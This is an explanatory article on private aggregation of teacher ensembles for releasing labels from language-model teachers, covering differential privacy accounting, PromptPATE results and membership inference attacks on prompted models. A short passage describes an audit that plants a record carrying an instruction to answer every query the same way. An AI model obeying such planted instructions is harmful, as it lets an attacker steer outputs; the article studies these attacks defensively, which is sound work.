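# Private aggregation of teacher ensembles for releasing data labelled by language models

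## What is released and what differential privacy promises

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) is a method for learning from confidential records while limiting what anyone can learn about any one record. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced it and tested it on images, census data and medical tables. The holder of the records splits them among many models (the teachers), has the teachers vote on the label of an input that is not confidential, adds random noise to the vote counts, and publishes the winning label. Language models suit this method well because a few records in a prompt are enough to make one a teacher. Repeating the vote over many inputs produces a labelled dataset that the holder can share, put in a prompt or use to train another model.

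A hospital might have about 34,000 records of diabetic patients, each marked with whether the patient was readmitted within thirty days of discharge. Other hospitals want a labelled dataset for the same prediction task, and this hospital has found that a language model predicts readmission well when its prompt contains a few of the records. It cannot publish the records. With PATE, it would instead publish case descriptions from a non-sensitive source, such as a public collection, each paired with the label that has the most teacher votes after noise is added. The hospital would keep the records, the vote counts and the teachers, which are prompts or fine-tuned weights derived from the records. Papernot and colleagues also tested releasing the ensemble's full probability vector for the student to learn from, instead of only the top label. Accuracy rose, but too little to justify the extra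 privacy loss.

The privacy guarantee covers only the private records behind the labels, so the inputs need to be non-sensitive. If the hospital used its own new patients' notes as inputs, it would publish those notes word for word, and no amount of noise on the labels would protect them.

### Why raw answers leak

The simplest alternative is to skip the voting and noise, put the records in a prompt, and publish whatever the model answers. The standard test of whether this is safe is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who already holds a candidate record tries to decide whether it was among the private ones. If the dataset contains only diabetic patients, a successful attack reveals that the person described in the record has diabetes. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*,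 make the same point about clinical notes behind a question-answering tool for one disease.

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, ran the first such attack on prompted language models. They gave GPT-3 (the Babbage version) a prompt containing a single private example from dbpedia, a text classification dataset, then submitted that example and 50 others from the dataset that were not in the prompt. The attacker looked only at the probability the model gave to the correct class for each example, and guessed "member" where it was high. Over 100 different prompts, the average AUC was 0.84. AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct accusations against false ones, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

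An average over all thresholds can hide the most serious risk, though, because an attacker may be content to identify a few people with near certainty. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, therefore also measured the share of members an attack identifies when it mistakes only one non-member in a thousand for a member. On film-review sentiment, the attack identified 13.7% of members when a GPT-2 prompt contained four private examples, against 0.2% when the model was fine-tuned on the data. With only four members per prompt, the first estimate is very noisy (its standard deviation is larger than the estimate), but the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was similar on two of the three other datasets.

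Hiding the probabilities does not fix this. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, used only the text that the model returned. One of their attacks repeats the candidate record with a wrong label until the model returns that label, and uses the number of repetitions to infer whether the record was in the context. On a measure where guessing scores zero, this attack exceeded 95% against LLaMA on two datasets and 60% against GPT-3.5 on a third. Kulkarni and colleagues reached AUCs of about 0.89 on questions about news articles, using paraphrased versions of the private text and no probabilities from the target, though their target models were small. For models that predict from a table in their context, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, measured an AUC of 0.55 for an attacker who sees only labels, 0.73 for one who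 sees probabilities, and 0.96 for one who can also add examples to the context.

The hospital's published dataset can still leak information about its patients, even though outsiders never query the model with a patient's record and the labels belong to other inputs. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this situation with image, tabular and small text models, and found that the private data still leaked. In one example, a teacher's training set included a photograph of a red parrot. From a model's predictions on ten other images, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability the teacher gave to their being birds.

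The same problem arises in a newer setting, where language models learn from a teacher's feedback on their own writing. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher confidential reference answers in mathematics, medical questions and code, which the student never saw. Attacks based on the probability the finished student assigned to the reference answers did poorly (mean AUC 0.614 for the best of them on each model), which could have suggested that the student was safe. But an attack on text freshly sampled from the student reached an AUC of 0.875.

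These students, however, learned from whole probability distributions, which carry much more information than a list of bare labels. Duan and colleagues (in the 2024 paper) also found that a plain majority vote over separate prompts brought their attack close to guessing, even without noise. Close votes are still a risk. If 250 teachers split 126 to 124, moving one teacher's vote creates a tie, so one patient's record may decide the published label, and someone who knows the other records could notice. Experiments with particular attacks cannot rule this out for every record and every future attack, but a proof can if the procedure adds noise.

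### The definition

The proof concerns two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. Let M be the whole random procedure that turns records into published labels. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Whatever the hospital publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without this patient's record. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all the other records and has unlimited computing power.

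Whether two datasets count as "neighbouring" depends on two choices. The first is whether they differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their practical guide, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, that the same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee under replacement. The second choice is what counts as a record. If a patient has five admissions in the data and the proof covers one admission, the patient's guarantee is considerably weaker than the stated ε suggests.

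δ is usually described as the probability that the ε limit fails. This description is imprecise, but it is good enough for choosing a value. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) covers more exact interpretations, all fairly technical. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a δ of roughly 1/n^1.1 for n records, which is about 10⁻⁵ for the hospital.

PATE relies mainly on two properties of the definition. The first is post-processing, which means that any computation on the output that never goes back to the records causes no further privacy loss. For example, other hospitals can filter the released labels, correct them by hand, or train fifty models on them. DP-SGD, the main alternative, instead protects one model by adding noise during its training.

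The other property, composition, works against the publisher because each further release from the same records increases the privacy loss. In the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so 100 labels at 0.1 each give a total of 10. Better theorems give a lower total, and for the same 100 labels Papernot and colleagues get about 5.8 in their 2016 paper if they allow a δ of 10⁻⁵.

Most current PATE work does this bookkeeping in Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Ilya Mironov introduced in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017). Instead of limiting the ratio of the two probabilities at every output, RDP limits an average of that ratio raised to a power λ, the order. With P and Q as the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, the quantity is

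$$D_\lambda(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\lambda}\right],$$

and the RDP cost at order λ is a ceiling on it over all neighbouring pairs. A high order puts more weight on the rare outputs that give a person away, and in the limit of infinite λ the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. The attraction is that costs at the same order simply add, with very little slack for Gaussian noise, which later versions of PATE use. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, give the rule for turning the total back into an ordinary ε:

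$$\varepsilon=\mathrm{RDP}(\lambda)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda-1}.$$

The publisher can choose the λ that gives the smallest ε. If a run of queries has a total privacy loss of 0.025λ at order λ, and δ is 10⁻⁵, then λ = 5 gives ε = 3.0, λ = 22 gives 1.1, and λ = 100 gives 2.6. All three guarantees hold for the same release, and ε = 1.1 is the one worth reporting. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) improved the conversion rule a little further, and *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of such conversions.

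### What ε lets an attacker infer

It is hard to have intuitions about ε directly. Odds are easier. Suppose an attacker starts with some probability that a certain patient is in the data, and then reads the published labels. By Bayes' rule the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio: how likely these labels were with the patient in the data, over how likely they were without. Leaving δ aside, differential privacy says that this ratio is at most e^ε. (The connection runs both ways. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) cites a proof that the definition is equivalent to limits of this kind on the odds.) The multiplier is 1.22 for ε = 0.2, 2.72 for ε = 1, and 2,981 for ε = 8. In terms of probabilities, the most the attacker can end up believing is:

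| Belief before | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 23.2% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 99.97% |

The definition also limits attacks when applied to the set S of outputs that lead the attacker to accuse someone of being a member. At ε = 1, an attack that falsely accuses 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. Wahdany and colleagues' strongest attack on unprotected tables identified 75.4% of members at the same false accusation rate.

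Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε under one strong and values below ten reasonable. I think the table makes "reasonable" hard to defend as a description of the proven guarantee, since at ε = 8 the proof allows an attacker to go from a 1% suspicion to near certainty. The case for such values is that real attacks do far worse than the proof allows. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a text-only attack whose AUC stayed around or below 0.6 at ε = 1, 3 and 8, and in TabPATE's tests an attack that reads probabilities was close to guessing even at ε = 10. But a publisher who chooses ε = 8 on this evidence is relying on the attacks that people happened to try, and differential privacy was meant to remove that reliance. At ε = 0.2 the proof is enough by itself, and this level is realistic, since Duan and colleagues (2023) report 0.147 for a GPT-3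 prompt built with PATE.

No value of ε prevents inferences about a person that could be made without their record. If the published labels show that patients on a certain drug tend to be readmitted, then everyone on that drug becomes easier to predict, including people who have never been to the hospital. Differential privacy limits only the difference that a person's own record makes. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) compares an attacker's conclusions with those the same attacker would have drawn had the record been replaced by a default value, and shows that the two differ by at most e^ε − 1 in statistical distance. This bound is 0.22 at ε = 0.2. Above ε ≈ 0.69 it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so the bound is uninformative.

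### The original design

PATE provides this guarantee in three steps. First, the holder splits the records into disjoint shares and trains one teacher on each. In the 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues did this with the hospital records, a real public dataset, training 250 teachers on 34,104 records, or about 136 each. Each teacher was a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

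Because the shares are disjoint, each record reaches only one teacher, and that teacher has one vote. However much changing a record changes its teacher, at most one vote moves from one label to another, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. The privacy proof rests entirely on this bound and requires no knowledge of how the teachers work, which is convenient when the teacher is a language model behind a company's interface. If a record were in ten shares, it could move ten votes, and the same ε would need ten times as much noise. For the patient with five admissions, a simple remedy is to put all five in the same share, so that the patient can move only one vote.

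The second step is the noisy vote. For an input x, let n_j(x) be the number of teachers that chose label j. The published label is

$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\left\{n_j(x)+\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)\right\},$$

where Lap(1/γ) is a fresh draw from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape with scale 1/γ. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy. (The 2016 paper says the opposite at the point where it introduces the formula, but its own analysis has it the right way round.) Each answer then costs at most 2γ, so the γ = 0.05 used for the image experiments, noise of scale 20, gives the 0.1 per label from before.

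In the earlier vote of 126 to 124, the first label always wins without noise, but moving one vote to the other label produces a tie. With noise of scale 20, the first label wins 52.5% of the time before the vote moves and 50% after, so nobody can learn much from one such answer. When the vote is 180 to 70, the noise overturns the majority 0.77% of the time, or 0.84% if one vote moves. The label is therefore almost always the teachers' real choice and still barely depends on any one record.

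The third part is the student, a model that learns from the released labels. If the hospital instead let outsiders query the noisy vote directly, each answer would add to the privacy loss, and the total would grow without limit. The teachers have no protection either, so anyone who obtained one could attack it as in the experiments above. With a student, the privacy loss stops growing after the last label is released, and the post-processing property lets the hospital publish the student's weights as well. For a language model, the student can be a prompt made up of the released pairs.

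On the readmission task, a student trained on 500 labels reached 93.94% accuracy at ε = 1.44 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 93.81% for a model with direct access to all the records. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a student trained on 100 labels reached 98.00% at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.18% for a model with direct access. Both ε values come from an analysis that counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree, and they would be much higher without it.

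## Turning one language model into many teachers

Each random forest in the original design learned about readmission only from its own 136 patient records. A pretrained language model can already read a case description and predict, to some extent, which patients will be readmitted. The hospital only has to adapt it, either by putting a different handful of records into each of many prompts to one frozen model, or by fine-tuning a separate copy on each share of the records.

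### Prompts or fine-tuned copies

A prompted teacher is an instruction, a few labelled records and a space for the new input. With four records per prompt, the hospital's 34,104 records would make 8,526 teachers instead of 250. A larger ensemble tolerates more noise. If ten times as many teachers split their votes in the same proportions, the hospital can add ten times as much noise without overturning the majority more often, and the RDP bound on the privacy loss from each answer falls by a factor of a hundred. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the number of answers a publisher can release at a fixed ε grows with the square of the number of teachers, and that the supply of private data usually limits prompted ensembles.

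Computing costs matter when there are many teachers, since every teacher has to process every query. If four records and a new case come to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), 250 teachers answering 500 queries would process 250 million tokens. That would cost about $250 at the price of $1 per million tokens that Cohen and colleagues quote. Using all 8,526 teachers for the same queries would cost about $8,500.

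Fine-tuning a full copy of the model for each teacher takes much more storage than prompting. Duan and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that attacked prompted GPT-3, put one copy of RoBERTa base, a small language model with 125 million parameters, at about 500 megabytes, so 250 copies would fill 125 gigabytes. A prompt takes less than one kilobyte. Adapters remove most of this difference. The common kind, LoRA, freezes the model and trains only small matrices added to its layers. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) trained 128 adapters of about 0.6 million parameters each on one frozen GPT-2-small, and all 128 together are smaller than that model. Training time is also less of a problem than the number of teachers suggests, because the shares are disjoint, so 250 runs over 136 records each together process as much data as one run over the whole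 dataset.

The harder constraint on fine-tuning is data, because each teacher needs enough records to learn from. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani had only 2,064 records, so they let the shares overlap, placing each record in exactly 64 of the 128. In PATE, this overlap would require more noise or weaken the privacy guarantee, because one record could change 64 votes. Their method instead uses PAC privacy, which limits an attacker's success when the training data are drawn at random in a known way, rather than for every possible dataset. SeqPATE, which *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes, keeps the shares disjoint and trains one text-generating teacher on each.

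Fine-tuning lets a teacher learn patterns that no single record shows. Suppose the hospital runs a follow-up clinic that makes its heart patients somewhat less likely to return than heart patients elsewhere. A teacher fine-tuned on several hundred records might learn this, but a teacher with one record in its prompt cannot. Adding more one-record teachers does not help, because the vote combines their answers without pooling the evidence in their records. Prompts therefore suit tasks that the base model can nearly do already, where an example mainly clarifies what the labels mean.

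Prompts have the practical advantage of working with any model that returns an answer, including commercial ones whose weights are not released. However, the company running a commercial model receives the records. In *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to methods for closed models. The ε of the published labels does not cover what the provider sees. A hospital that cannot accept this can run an open-weight model on its own machines and build the same prompts there.

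### PromptPATE

Duan and colleagues call their prompt-based version PromptPATE. In their main experiments, they built 200 teachers from GPT-3 Babbage, a small commercial model. Each teacher's prompt held an instruction and one labelled example, drawn at random without replacement from the private dataset, so the ensemble used 200 private examples in total.

They then took at most 500 unlabelled inputs, which they treated as public. In the basic setting, these came from the same dataset as the private examples, and in a harder setting, they came from a different source. Each teacher received every input and returned probabilities for the next token, which in this format is the name of a class. The teacher voted for the class with the highest probability.

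Before counting votes, they corrected the probabilities, because a prompt with a single example tends to bias the model towards that example's label. The correction, contextual calibration, divides the model's probabilities for a real input by those it gives for an input with no content, such as "N/A", and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt contains one positive film review, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the input is "N/A". For a real review, it gives 0.6 to "positive" and 0.4 to "negative". Dividing these by 0.7 and 0.3 and rescaling gives 0.39 and 0.61, so the vote goes to "negative". Without this step, many teachers would vote for the label of their own example, causing disagreements that had nothing to do with the input.

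The teachers' labels then go through the version of the noisy vote that gives no answer when too few teachers vote for the leading label. This produces a list of public inputs with released labels.

A conventional PATE student would be a classifier trained on that list, but a classifier needs many labels and each one adds to the privacy loss. Duan and colleagues instead used a prompt as the student, made up of a single released pair of an input and its label. One query would be enough to produce this prompt, but a prompt's accuracy varies a lot with its example, so they labelled a few hundred inputs, tried the released pairs as prompts, and kept the one that best reproduced the released labels on held-out inputs.

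The hospital scores the candidate prompts on the labels it has already released. The private records have true labels, but using them to choose the winner could reveal information about patients. Suppose that two candidates tie on all the hospital's patients except one. Whichever prompt the hospital publishes, someone who knows the other patients' records can work out how that patient's case came out. To prevent this, the hospital would have to add noise to the scores and count the selection towards its total ε. Scoring on released labels is post-processing, so it adds nothing to ε, however many candidates the hospital compares. But some of those labels are wrong, so the procedure finds the prompt that agrees best with the teachers, including their mistakes.

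### What it achieved

The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) on four classification tasks: sentiment of film reviews (sst2), topics of news articles (agnews), types of question (trec) and topics of encyclopaedia entries (dbpedia). "Zero-shot" means an instruction with no examples. The next column gives the accuracy of the teachers' vote without noise, and "best private prompt" is the most accurate prompt built from private examples with no privacy protection. T is the number of votes that the leading label needed, and δ is 10⁻⁶ throughout. The Claude rows come from a second experiment with 400 teachers and only 200 public inputs.

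| Task | Model | Zero-shot | Teachers' vote | Best private prompt | Student | ε | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 | GPT-3 Babbage | 76.3 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 0.178 | 180 of 200 |
| agnews | GPT-3 Babbage | 62.0 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 71.7 | 0.248 | 180 of 200 |
| trec | GPT-3 Babbage | 40.7 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 52.8 | 0.281 | 180 of 200 |
| dbpedia | GPT-3 Babbage | 44.2 | 81.6 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 0.194 | 170 of 200 |
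| sst2 | Claude v1 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 0.048 | 390 of 400 |
| agnews | Claude v1 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 82.7 | 74.6 | 0.056 | 360 of 400 |
| trec | Claude v1 | 69.0 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 0.068 | 320 of 400 |
| dbpedia | Claude v1 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 0.042 | 320 of 400 |

The noise in the vote (σ2) had a standard deviation of 20 votes for GPT-3 and 50 for Claude. The noise in the threshold test (σ1) was much smaller, with a standard deviation of 1 vote in six of the eight rows and 5 votes for agnews on GPT-3 and dbpedia on Claude.

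On three of the four GPT-3 tasks, the student came within about a point of the noiseless vote, which is remarkable for a prompt with one example. On trec it lost almost five points. It was 5.0 to 6.5 points behind the unprotected baseline on all four tasks, so the paper's statement that private prompts closely match that baseline is a little generous for GPT-3. The baseline is also not a true upper limit, because it is the best of only 200 candidate prompts, a number limited by cost.

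The larger GPT-3 Curie did better on film reviews, reaching 92.3% at ε = 0.147, compared with 95.2% for the best private prompt. (The abstract pairs 92.7% with that ε, but in the results table 92.7% belongs to the run with public reviews from another source, at ε = 0.154.) Differences this small mean little because Duan and colleagues scored each student on 300 test examples to save money, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for an accuracy near 75%.

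A membership inference attack was also used to check whether the student prompt gives away the teachers' examples. The members were the private examples from all the teachers' prompts, and the attack's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on the four tasks, about the same as guessing. The same kind of attack had reached an AUC of 0.84 on dbpedia when the prompt contained the private example directly.

With dbpedia as the private data and news articles as the public inputs, the student's accuracy levelled off after about 100 of the 500 queries, at an ε below 0.2. Hanke and colleagues saw a similar plateau at about ε = 0.3. Their plausible explanation is that the student contains only a few examples, so once there are a hundred candidates to choose from, another is rarely better than the best of them. The hospital could stop early if it wants only a prompt, but if it wants a dataset for training other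 models, more labels remain useful and ε keeps rising with each query.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Hanke and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew the original Babbage model in early 2024 and replaced it with a second version. Their paper is the closest thing to a replication, but its PromptPATE figures for sst2 and trec are identical to the 2023 ones, including the standard deviations, so only its two new tasks add evidence. On Mpqa, another sentiment task, the student scored 79.0% with Babbage and 92.1% with Claude 2.1. On Disaster, which tests whether the model can tell if a sentence concerns a disaster, it scored 58.0% with Babbage and 71.0% with Claude. Hanke and colleagues estimated that building the student cost $9.72 with Babbage and $48.24 with Claude.

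### Where the agreement comes from

An ε of 0.2 is much smaller than the noise alone would guarantee. Under the worst-case rule in Papernot and colleagues' 2018 paper, 500 answers with a noise scale of 20 would give about ε = 9.6, before counting the threshold test. The reported figures are low because the accounting assigns a smaller privacy loss when the teachers agree, and in these experiments they usually agreed.

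Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers might agree because they are all the same model with different prompts. This seems very likely to be at least part of the explanation, since the 200 teachers share all of their weights and differ only in a single example. On an easy review, every copy would answer "positive" with any example or with none, so 200 identical answers would reveal nothing about the private data. For the same reason, releasing them incurs little privacy loss.

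High consensus alone does not show that the labels carry any information from the records. If the teachers' outputs did not depend on their examples at all, agreement would be perfect and ε tiny, but the hospital would have given up a little privacy for labels that the bare model would have produced anyway. The natural comparison is with the accuracy of zero-shot labelling, which uses no private data and so has ε = 0.

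The private examples seem to have helped a good deal with Babbage. The student beat zero-shot by 12.5 points on sst2, 9.7 on agnews, 12.1 on trec and 36.1 on dbpedia. With Claude, the gains were 3.0, 2.2, 10.3 and 2.9 points. Of these, only the gain on trec is clearly larger than the uncertainty from 300 test examples. At least part of the fall in ε came from changes other than the better model, since the Claude experiment also had twice as many teachers, more noise and fewer queries. These changes alone bring the worst-case figure down from 9.6 to about 2.2.

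Two smaller comparisons within GPT-3 separate the causes better. Replacing Babbage with Curie on sst2 changes the base model but not the amount of private data. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.0%, ε fell from 0.178 to 0.147, and the student's gain over zero-shot shrank from 12.5 points to 10.3, as one would expect if the extra agreement came from the base model. The other comparison keeps Babbage and gives each agnews teacher four examples instead of one. ε fell from 0.248 to 0.145 while the gain over zero-shot rose from 9.7 points to 11.5, so the additional agreement must have come from the private examples. Both are single comparisons with noisy accuracies, but together they suggest that teachers can agree because of the base model or because of their private examples, and that only the second kind of agreement justifies the privacy loss.

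Even a large gain over zero-shot does not show how much the records contributed. A student prompt includes a worked example, and any sensible example tells the model which label names to use and in what form. This may account for much of the jump on dbpedia, which has 14 classes whose names a small model could easily get wrong without a demonstration. A stricter control would have the bare model label the same public inputs, build a student from those labels in the same way, and compare the two students. None of the paper's three baselines does this. Building the control student takes little compute and no private data, so a hospital could do it before deciding whether to use its records. Comparing the bare model's labels with the released ones afterwards causes no further privacy loss, by post-processing, and the records can have made a difference only on inputs where the two labels differ.

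Private examples can also make a model worse. On Disaster, Hanke and colleagues list 76.4% for GPT-3 Davinci with no examples and 69.0% with private examples but no privacy protection. That may be due to a bad draw of examples, since the second figure varied by almost six points between runs, but on such a task the teachers could agree and still be less accurate than the model given only the instruction. Teachers that share a base model also share its errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain group of patients rarely returns, all 250 teachers may make the same mistake, and neither the noise nor the threshold will catch it, because both respond to disagreement. The original forests were trained separately on different patients, so they had no shared model from which to inherit errors.

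Fine-tuned teachers on one base model have this problem too, though they can differ more from it. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that their 128 adapters were unanimous at most positions in a text. The private articles still mattered, since the private system kept at least 74% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added over the public model. Part of the agreement came from the overlapping shares, as any two adapters had about half of their training records in common. They also noticed that when a model always picks its most probable next word, long outputs tend to become repetitive. Models repeating the same text agree almost perfectly, so the measured privacy loss looks small because the text is bad.

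When teachers do disagree, a prompted teacher is about as sensitive to its record as the proof allows. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, rebuilt PromptPATE on Mistral-7B with 200 one-example teachers to measure its actual leakage. An attacker who knew a patient's record could ask the ensemble to label the same case repeatedly. If the record was in a teacher's prompt, it often changed that teacher's vote predictably, and the measured leakage came close to the exact calculation for those vote counts. The equivalent attack on conventionally trained image classifiers revealed less, because each teacher had learned from roughly 250 examples and the random split made any one example's effect hard to predict. This fits the gap that Duan and colleagues found in 2024 between prompted and fine-tuned models.

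The leakage was much lower for ordinary queries, such as those a hospital would choose from a public source, on which the teachers mostly agree, but for PromptPATE it did not vanish. Chadha and colleagues also tested planted records, including an instruction to give the same answer to every query. Such a record controls its teacher on every query, which a single mislabelled example among 250 cannot do. It still controls only one vote, so the guarantee holds, but the hospital has a smaller margin between the proven limit and what an attacker can actually achieve.

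## The noisy vote and the privacy cost of one answer

PromptPATE uses a later version of the noisy vote than the original design did. In their 2018 paper, Papernot and colleagues replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and called the new rule GNMax. If n_i(x) is the vote count for label i, GNMax releases

$$\mathcal{M}_\sigma(x)=\arg\max_i\left\{n_i(x)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\right\},$$

where N(0, σ²) is a fresh draw for each label from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The unit of σ is votes, so with σ = 40 about two draws in three fall within 40 votes of zero.

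### The worst case

Suppose the hospital published a single count with Gaussian noise, and one record could change that count by Δ. By a standard result, the RDP cost at order λ would be λΔ²/(2σ²). When one record can change several counts, each with its own noise, Δ² becomes the sum of the squared changes. In PATE a record can move only one vote, which changes two counts by one each, so the squared changes add up to 2 and the cost of an answer is

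$$\mathrm{RDP}(\lambda)=\frac{2\lambda}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}.$$

Picking the largest noisy count is post-processing, so releasing the winning label cannot cost more than this.

The number of labels does not appear in the formula. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (Lebensold, Precup and Balle, 2024) describes the general case, in which one record may change all d counts by one, so the squared changes add up to d. In that case, the privacy loss with 150 labels would be 75 times that of a PATE vote. The formula is also somewhat loose, because λ/σ² would hold even if the hospital published every noisy count, and it publishes only the name of the largest.

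Even so, the privacy loss adds up quickly. With σ = 40, the total for 1,000 answers is 1,000λ/1,600 = 0.625λ. Converting this to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ adds 11.5/(λ − 1), and the sum is smallest near λ = 5, where ε = 3.1 + 2.9 = 6.0. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion that a patient is in the data could then become 80% confident.

More noise would lower ε but make the labels less reliable. To lower ε to 1 for the same 1,000 answers, the hospital would need a σ of about 219. With two possible labels, that much noise would overturn even a unanimous vote of its 250 teachers 21% of the time.

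### Charging for the actual votes

The worst-case privacy cost holds for every possible set of votes, including a tie, but most real votes are far from tied. If 240 teachers choose one label and 10 the other, changing one record can only shift the vote to 239 to 11 or 241 to 9, and the released label will almost certainly stay the same. Data-dependent analysis uses the actual vote counts and gives such an answer a lower privacy cost. Papernot and colleagues did this for Laplace noise in 2016. Their student model for house-number photographs learned from 1,000 answers, with a total ε of about 26 under the standard composition theorem and 8.19 under the data-dependent analysis.

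For GNMax, the calculation starts from q, a limit on the chance that the label with the most votes fails to win. A rival label i overtakes the leader only if its noise exceeds the leader's noise by more than the gap between their counts. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws has variance 2σ², which gives the probability for one rival. Adding up over all rivals gives

$$q=\frac12\sum_{i\neq *}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_*-n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

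where n_* is the leader's count and erfc, the complementary error function, measures how much of a bell curve lies in its tails. With only two labels, q is the exact probability.

The next step is Theorem 6 of the 2018 paper, which applies to any random procedure with a likely outcome. Suppose the procedure has RDP cost ε₁ at order μ₁ and ε₂ at order μ₂, and on dataset D it produces something other than the likely outcome with probability at most q. Suppose also that λ ≤ μ₁ and that

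$$q\left(\frac{\mu_1\,\mu_2}{(\mu_1-1)(\mu_2-1)}\right)^{\mu_2}\le\; e^{(\mu_2-1)\varepsilon_2}.$$

Under these conditions, every neighbouring dataset D′ satisfies

$$D_\lambda\big(\mathcal{M}(D)\,\|\,\mathcal{M}(D')\big)\le\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\left((1-q)\,A^{\lambda-1}+q\,B^{\lambda-1}\right),$$

$$A=\frac{1-q}{1-(q\,e^{\varepsilon_2})^{(\mu_2-1)/\mu_2}},\qquad B=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_1}}{q^{1/(\mu_1-1)}}.$$

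A and B both bound how likely an outcome is under D compared with D′, the ratio that differential privacy limits. A is the bound for the leading label. That label could be much less likely under D′ only if the other labels were much more likely, and the guarantee at order μ₂ limits their combined probability under D′ to the term subtracted in A's denominator. B bounds the average ratio over the other labels and comes from the guarantee at order μ₁.

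As q shrinks, A tends to 1, because labels that are nearly impossible under D are also nearly impossible under D′. B grows, but at any fixed λ below μ₁ its weight q shrinks faster than the term containing B grows. The expression inside the logarithm therefore tends to 1, and the privacy cost tends to zero. When the answer is nearly certain with or without a patient's record, an attacker who sees it learns almost nothing about that patient.

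The theorem works for any suitable μ₁ and μ₂, so the hospital can choose the pair that gives the lowest cost. For GNMax the best choice is μ₂ = σ√log(1/q) and μ₁ = μ₂ + 1, with ε₁ = μ₁/σ² and ε₂ = μ₂/σ² from the worst-case formula. Writing s for √log(1/q), the two limits simplify to

$$A=\frac{1-q}{1-q\,e^{2s/\sigma-1/\sigma^2}},\qquad B=e^{2s/\sigma+1/\sigma^2}.$$

The theorem can also give a figure higher than λ/σ². Both are valid limits, so the hospital uses the smaller one for each answer.

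### Two votes compared

Take 250 teachers, σ = 40 and order 7, where the worst-case cost is 7/1,600, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³.

With a vote of 240 to 10, the gap is 230 and q = ½ erfc(230/80), which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The noise would overturn this vote about once in 42,000 tries. Since s = 3.26, B = 1.178 and B⁶ = 2.67, while A is about 1.000004. The first term inside the logarithm is 1.0000014 and the second is 0.0000639. The logarithm of their sum is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, and dividing by 6 gives a privacy cost of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

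With a vote of 140 to 110, the gap is 30 and q is about 0.30. The theorem gives 0.034, nearly eight times the worst-case figure of 4.4 × 10⁻³, so the hospital uses the worst-case figure. This answer uses about 400 times as much of the privacy budget as the other one and has a 30% chance of differing from the label most teachers chose. At these settings, the theorem gives a smaller figure than the worst-case formula only when the gap is at least about 118 votes, for example 184 to 66.

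The theorem's figures are still higher than they need to be. With only two labels, we can easily compute the divergence directly from the two winning probabilities before and after a vote moves. It is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the first vote and 2.6 × 10⁻³ for the second, so the real difference is closer to a thousandfold.

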